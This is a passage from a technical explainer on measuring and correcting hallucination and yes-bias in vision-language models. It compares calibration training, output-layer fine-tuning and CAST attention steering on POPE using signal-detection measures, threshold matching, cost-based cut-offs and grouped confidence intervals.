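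where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s estimates how well the picture supports the model's description. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 costs 1.62 points in the middle term, compared with 0.22 at a confidence of 0.33. The squared penalty also makes honesty the best policy. If a model is right 70% of the time, the average squared error is 0.21 when it states 0.7 and 0.30 when it states 1.

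Nobody had labeled whether the model's descriptions were accurate, so the researchers computed s from the model's own word probabilities. They compared the probabilities of the words in a description given the real picture and given a copy with 80% of it masked. A large change means the description depends on the picture. The score s is high when the change is large and the model was also sure of each word. In a check on 1,500 descriptions, s separated those that Gemini 3 Pro judged correct from the others with an AUROC of 0.746, so it is useful but much less reliable than a true label.

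The table shows averages over 13 tests for Qwen3-VL-4B. RLCR, an earlier method, rewards a single confidence score in the same way.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 0.421 | 0.524 |
| RLCR, one confidence | 70.4% | 0.167 | 0.694 |
| Two confidences, no reward based on s | 70.1% | 0.164 | 0.682 |
| Two confidences, with reward based on s | 71.5% | 0.121 | 0.751 |
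| Full method | 72.7% | 0.098 | 0.763 |

The full method also gives a slightly larger penalty to poorly supported words in responses that scored below average. Asking for two scores did not help by itself. The improvement over RLCR came from rewarding the model for being unsure when the picture gave little support to its description.

Much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from higher accuracy. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%. At that confidence, the rise in accuracy to 72.7% would alone have cut ECE to about 0.21. The rest of the drop, from 0.21 to 0.098, comes from lower confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter model, ECE fell from 0.401 to 0.071.

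The researchers then removed the pictures from DynaMath, a set of mathematics problems that depend on them, and measured the average stated confidence.

| Qwen3-VL-4B | With the picture | Without the picture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.6% | 69.8% | 22.8 points |
| RLCR | 93.7% | 53.2% | 40.5 points |
| *VL-Calibration* | 83.4% | 21.8% | 61.6 points |

Before this training, the model was badly overconfident: it was 70% sure of its answer about a picture it never received. Training removed most of that overconfidence. But noticing that a picture is missing is much easier than noticing that a kitchen in a picture has no refrigerator, and the earlier review of the trained model's errors showed that it could still be confident about details it had invented.

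*VL-Calibration* does not report results for yes and no answers separately, so its effect on yes-bias is unknown. The estimate s could also be misleading when an object is absent. A model may correctly write "there is no refrigerator" when given the original picture and be just as likely to write it when most of the picture is masked. Because masking changes little in this case, s is low, and the reward trains the model to be less confident in a correct observation. A test on matched positive and negative questions would show whether this happens.

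### Data, overshooting and transfer

The output-layer training from Li and colleagues, which nearly eliminated LLaVA-1.5-7B's strong preference for yes, needs no new labels. The model writes new captions for its own training pictures, and a program finds the phrases that mention absent objects. Training then makes those phrases less likely while still including examples of correct answers. On POPEv2, the test with covered objects, this lowered the false-acceptance rate to 16%, compared with 46% for HA-DPO and 37% for POVID, two earlier methods that used preference pairs.

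The larger Qwen2-VL-72B also ended up close to neutral. Its criterion, calculated from the published rates, went from −0.62 to +0.13. Qwen2-VL-2B had leaned towards no, and its criterion went from +0.19 to −0.02, so the method doesn't push every model towards no. LLaVA-NeXT-13B kept much of its preference for yes, and its criterion went from −0.59 to −0.42.

| Method | Training data | Lean after training | Evidence from other kinds of question |
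|---|---|---|---|
| LRV-Instruction | 400,000 instructions written by GPT-4 | slightly towards no on MME, strongly towards yes on adversarial POPE | mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on GQA's open-ended questions rose from 41% to 64% |
| *VaPR* | 30,000 pairs; LLaVA-1.5 already gained from 3,000 | towards no on NaturalBench in some models | average gains on ten varied tests, but little or none on university-level questions |
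| Hard negatives, corrected loss | 1,996 questions with two wrong answers each | towards yes on adversarial POPE | gains on spatial multiple-choice questions, little on true/false statements |
| *VL-Calibration* | 12,000 problems with known answers | not reported | better calibration on most of 13 tests, mainly of mathematics and reasoning |
| Output-layer training | 10,000 to 48,000 examples, from existing data | close to neutral on POPEv2 in most models | gains on MME, hardly any on a test with several objects per question |

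The amount of training data is a poor guide to computing time. *VL-Calibration* used fewer examples than LRV-Instruction, but it needed about 240 hours of computing on H200 chips for the 4-billion-parameter model and 1,900 for the 30-billion-parameter one, because the model has to generate eight responses to each problem. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, training only the output layer took 10 hours on graphics processors, compared with 26 for fine-tuning the whole model. It also raised the F1 score on POPEv2 from 81.9% to 83.4%, while applying the same training to all the weights lowered the score to 80.4%.

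The evidence for transfer is broadest for *VaPR*, whose training pairs cover ten kinds of task, from colors and counting to full captions. LRV-Instruction provides some evidence for false premises. When test instructions mentioned absent objects, activities or attributes, GPT-4 rated the accuracy of mPLUG-Owl's replies at 4.2 out of 10 before the training and 8.9 after it. But the test instructions came from the same pipeline as the training data, and the premise training designed by Li, Fang and colleagues has the same weakness. A developer who needs a model to handle both false premises and plain yes/no questions should include both in the training data, each with matching examples in which the object is present.

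## Checking that a correction helped

A correction that makes a model answer "no" more often will reduce false acceptances even if the model is no better at telling present objects from absent ones, so a drop in false acceptances alone doesn't show that the correction helped. As a control, Jayakumar and Thilak lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's "yes" score by the same amount on every adversarial POPE question. The published precision and recall imply that false acceptances fell from 182 to about 92 of 1,500, while misses rose from 326 to 413. Accuracy stayed at about 83%.

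### CAST before and after

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, propose a correction meant to improve the model's use of the picture. They found that about two thirds of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 attention heads put more attention on the image when the model is given a request such as "Please describe this image in detail" than when it is asked an ordinary question. For each head, they trained a small classifier to identify the kind of request from the head's output, and they kept the 100 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each of these heads, they computed the average difference in output between the two kinds of request over 1,000 examples. When the model answers a new question, CAST adds 1.5 times that difference to the head's output, which takes almost no extra time.

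The counts below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on two versions of POPE. The rates, d' and c follow from them.

| | Popular, before | Popular, with CAST | Random, before | Random, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 1,500) | 1,360 | 1,277 | 1,340 | 1,290 |
| Misses | 140 | 223 | 160 | 210 |
| False acceptances (of 1,500) | 274 | 120 | 197 | 83 |
| Yes-rate | 54.5% | 46.6% | 51.2% | 45.8% |
| Accuracy | 86.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 90.2% |
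| d' | 2.23 | 2.45 | 2.36 | 2.68 |
| c | −0.21 | +0.18 | −0.06 | +0.26 |

On the popular version, CAST removed 154 false acceptances and added 83 misses. The rise in d' suggests the model became somewhat better at telling present objects from absent ones. The criterion moved by 0.39, which turned a slight lean towards yes into a similarly slight lean towards no. On the random version, CAST introduced a lean where there had been hardly any.

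### Two baselines for one model

In their main results, Li, Ye and colleagues report a much larger gain on the popular version, from 81.9% to 88.3%, over a baseline that used random sampling. The baseline's accuracy and F1 imply a hit rate of about 73% and a false-acceptance rate of 9%, so c was about +0.37 and the model leaned towards no. CAST raised the yes-rate from 41% to 47%. It therefore seems to correct a yes-bias in one comparison, where accuracy rises by 2.4 points, and a no-bias in the other, where accuracy rises by 6.4 points.

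The counts also vary more than they should. The popular and random versions share their positive questions, so a model that always picks the most likely token should get the same number of hits on both. In the audit by Jayakumar and Thilak, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 1,191 on both versions. Here it got 1,360 and 1,340 without CAST, and 1,277 and 1,290 with it. Random sampling is the most likely reason.

Neither of the other two versions is a fully independent test, because the researchers chose CAST's strength and number of heads on the adversarial version, which uses the same photographs and positive questions. Accuracy on the adversarial version was 84.3% with 100 heads but only 80.8% with 75. Choosing the settings this way may therefore also have raised CAST's scores on the other two versions.

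### Moving only the threshold

Most papers omit the comparison that would settle the matter, which is between the corrected model and the original model with a different cut-off. If the original LLaVA-1.5-7B had accepted only 120 absent objects on the popular version, how many present objects would it still have found? A tester who has logged the gap g between the yes and no logits for every question can find out without running the model again:

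1. Sort the original model's gaps for the 1,500 negative questions from highest to lowest.
2. Put the cut-off between the 120th and the 121st, so that the original model also makes 120 false acceptances.
3. Count the positive questions with a gap above that cut-off.
4. Compare this count with CAST's 1,277 hits.

If the original model also gets about 1,277 hits, CAST has only moved the threshold. If the original model gets clearly fewer, CAST has improved discrimination at that false-acceptance rate.

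A rise in d' can't replace this comparison, because d' can also rise when only the threshold moves, if the two curves differ in width. The control with the fixed reduction moved only the threshold, yet d' rose by 0.19, from 1.95 to 2.14. CAST's gain on the popular version was only slightly larger, at 0.22.

CAST's published counts allow a rough estimate. When only the threshold moves, z(H) should change by s times the change in z(F), where s is the width of the negative curve divided by the width of the positive one. In two experiments that moved only LLaVA-1.5-7B's threshold, s was 0.49 for the control and, on the popular version, 0.77 for the crude rule Yin and colleagues used to turn close calls into yeses. The table shows the hit rate the original model should have at CAST's false-acceptance rate.

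| | Popular (8.0% false acceptances) | Random (5.5% false acceptances) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, equal widths (s = 1) | 79.4% | 77.9% |
| Original model, s = 0.77 | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Original model, s = 0.49 | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| CAST, measured | 85.1% | 86.0% |

On the popular version, CAST's advantage could be almost 6 points or zero. On the random version, CAST stays ahead under all three assumptions. CAST therefore probably improved discrimination somewhat, but by less than the equal-width d' indicates. With the crude rule alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 87.3% accuracy and a yes-rate of 46.5% on the popular version, compared with 88.6% and 46.6% with CAST, though the two studies started from different baselines.

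Another reason for caution is that CAST works by steering (adding a fixed direction to a model's internal states), which can move a threshold by itself. Dong and colleagues steered text-only models that had to decide whether an action was warranted, and this shifted the models' threshold for acting. When they trained models to imitate steered copies of themselves, the threshold shifted without a significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Steering with a random direction of the same size did not produce the shift. Running the same control on CAST would show whether its effect depends on the caption direction in particular.

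### Choosing the threshold from costs

The earlier rule for errors of unequal cost gave a cut-off for the logit gap. The same rule also gives one for P(yes). Let C_fa be the cost of a false acceptance and C_miss the cost of a miss. A yes costs (1 − P(yes)) × C_fa on average, and a no costs P(yes) × C_miss. Yes is the cheaper answer when

P(yes) > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

Suppose a rental agency uses a model to list the appliances in its photographs. Listing a refrigerator that isn't there costs $40 in refunds, and leaving out a real one costs $10 in lost bookings. The threshold for answering yes is 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. If P(yes) is 70%, a yes costs $12 on average and a no costs $7, so the agency should leave the refrigerator out. At 90%, a yes costs $4 and a no costs $9, so the agency should list the refrigerator.

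If P(yes) is poorly calibrated, the rule can lead to the more expensive answer. For example, the model might give P(yes) as 85% for a group of photographs when only 60% of them show a refrigerator. Under the rule, the model answers yes, which actually costs $16 on average, when answering no would cost $6. The agency should recalibrate P(yes) before applying the rule. Alternatively, it could choose the cut-off with the lowest total cost on labeled photographs, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Those photographs would need to contain refrigerators about as often as the ones the agency will use the model on.

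Whether a correction helps also depends on how much each kind of error matters. If a false acceptance counts four times as much as a miss, the original model's weighted error total on the popular version is 4 × 274 + 140 = 1,236, and CAST's is 703. If a miss counts four times as much as a false acceptance, the original model does better, with a total of 834 against CAST's 1,012. CAST is better as long as a miss counts less than about 1.9 times as much as a false acceptance. If only one question in ten were positive, that limit would be about 17. The comparison is fair only if the original model and CAST each use their own best cut-off.

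### Checks to run in order

The first step is to run the model before and after the correction with the same prompt, readout, numerical precision and decoding method. In the readout audit, comparing the wrong two tokens changed F1 by 6.1 points. A repeat run of the unchanged model shows how much the answers vary without the correction. When Jayakumar and Thilak repeated their adversarial run, 2,998 of the 3,000 answers stayed the same.

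The next step is to score both sets of answers against corrected labels, which needs only the saved answers. RePOPE's error rates imply that about 39 negative and 140 positive labels in the popular version are wrong. Up to a third of CAST's 120 remaining false acceptances could therefore be correct, as could some of its 83 additional misses.

An evaluation should report results on positive questions as well as negative ones, and count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting the correct answers that a method makes wrong, which totals like CAST's can hide. Conversely, Zhou points out that on a test with many positive cases, a model can gain accuracy just by saying yes more readily, without getting better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

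Free descriptions need the same two-sided check, for invented objects and for real objects left out. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six corrections on three older open models. With LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the methods that reduced invented objects also tended to reduce mentions of real ones, with a correlation of 0.73. In its own tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, CAST, which was not among the six, lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 52.8% to 34.6%, while the share of real objects mentioned rose from 77.3% to 78.2%. A higher threshold for saying "yes" cannot explain these results, so they are better evidence of improved perception than the POPE counts.

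The next check is to test the correction on a second type of question. Redistributing attention reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate on six tests but lowered its accuracy on MME, and Chodavarapu's fine-tuning improved the same model's results on multiple-choice questions but biased it toward yes on adversarial POPE questions. Fazli and colleagues also ran their six corrections on MMStar, a test of perception, reasoning, science and mathematics. Only two of 18 combinations of method and model gained more than 1 point on questions about fine visual detail, and most lost accuracy. One method, AGLA, raised LLaVA-1.5's score in mathematics by 6.4 points but lowered its score in science and technology by 10.4. Li, Ye and colleagues report that CAST improved results on questions about text in pictures from 74.3% to 77.5%, compared with a baseline that always took the most likely token. On HallusionBench,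 accuracy rose only from 46.0% to 46.8%.

Calibration should be recomputed at the base rate expected in use. On the balanced popular version, 83% of the original model's yes answers and 91% of CAST's were right. If one question in ten were positive and the hit and false-acceptance rates stayed the same, those shares would fall to 36% and 54%, so 90% confidence in a yes would be far too high for either model. ECE at that base rate can be estimated from a balanced test by adjusting P(yes) for the new base rate, then weighting each positive question by 0.2 and each negative one by 1.8.

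### Confidence intervals grouped by image

POPE asks six questions about each of its 500 photographs. If a photograph is dark or crowded, the model may get several of them wrong, so 3,000 answers contain less information than 3,000 answers about different photographs would. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that allows for this and also uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. For each question, let x be 1 if only the corrected model was right, −1 if only the original was right, and 0 otherwise. With n questions and an average x̄, the standard error of the gain in accuracy is

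SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over photographs (Σ over its questions (x − x̄))²).

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain.

CAST's gain on the popular version shows how much the grouping can matter. At least 237 answers must have changed, 154 for the better and 83 for the worse. If only these changed and the questions were independent, the gain would be 2.4 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.4. Further changes in both directions would widen the interval. On three text-only tests, Miller found that grouping made the standard error of a model's score between 1.1 and 3 times as large. If grouping doubled the standard error here, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 4.4 points. If grouping tripled it, the interval would include zero.

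*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes paired and grouped intervals from a table of per-question results.

Miller's formula covers averages such as accuracy. Resampling is easier for d', c and the matched-threshold comparison. Each resample consists of 500 photographs drawn at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, with all six questions kept for each photograph drawn. Every measure is then recalculated for both versions of the model, with a new matched cut-off chosen each time. After a few thousand resamples, the middle 95% of the differences between the two versions gives the 95% confidence interval.
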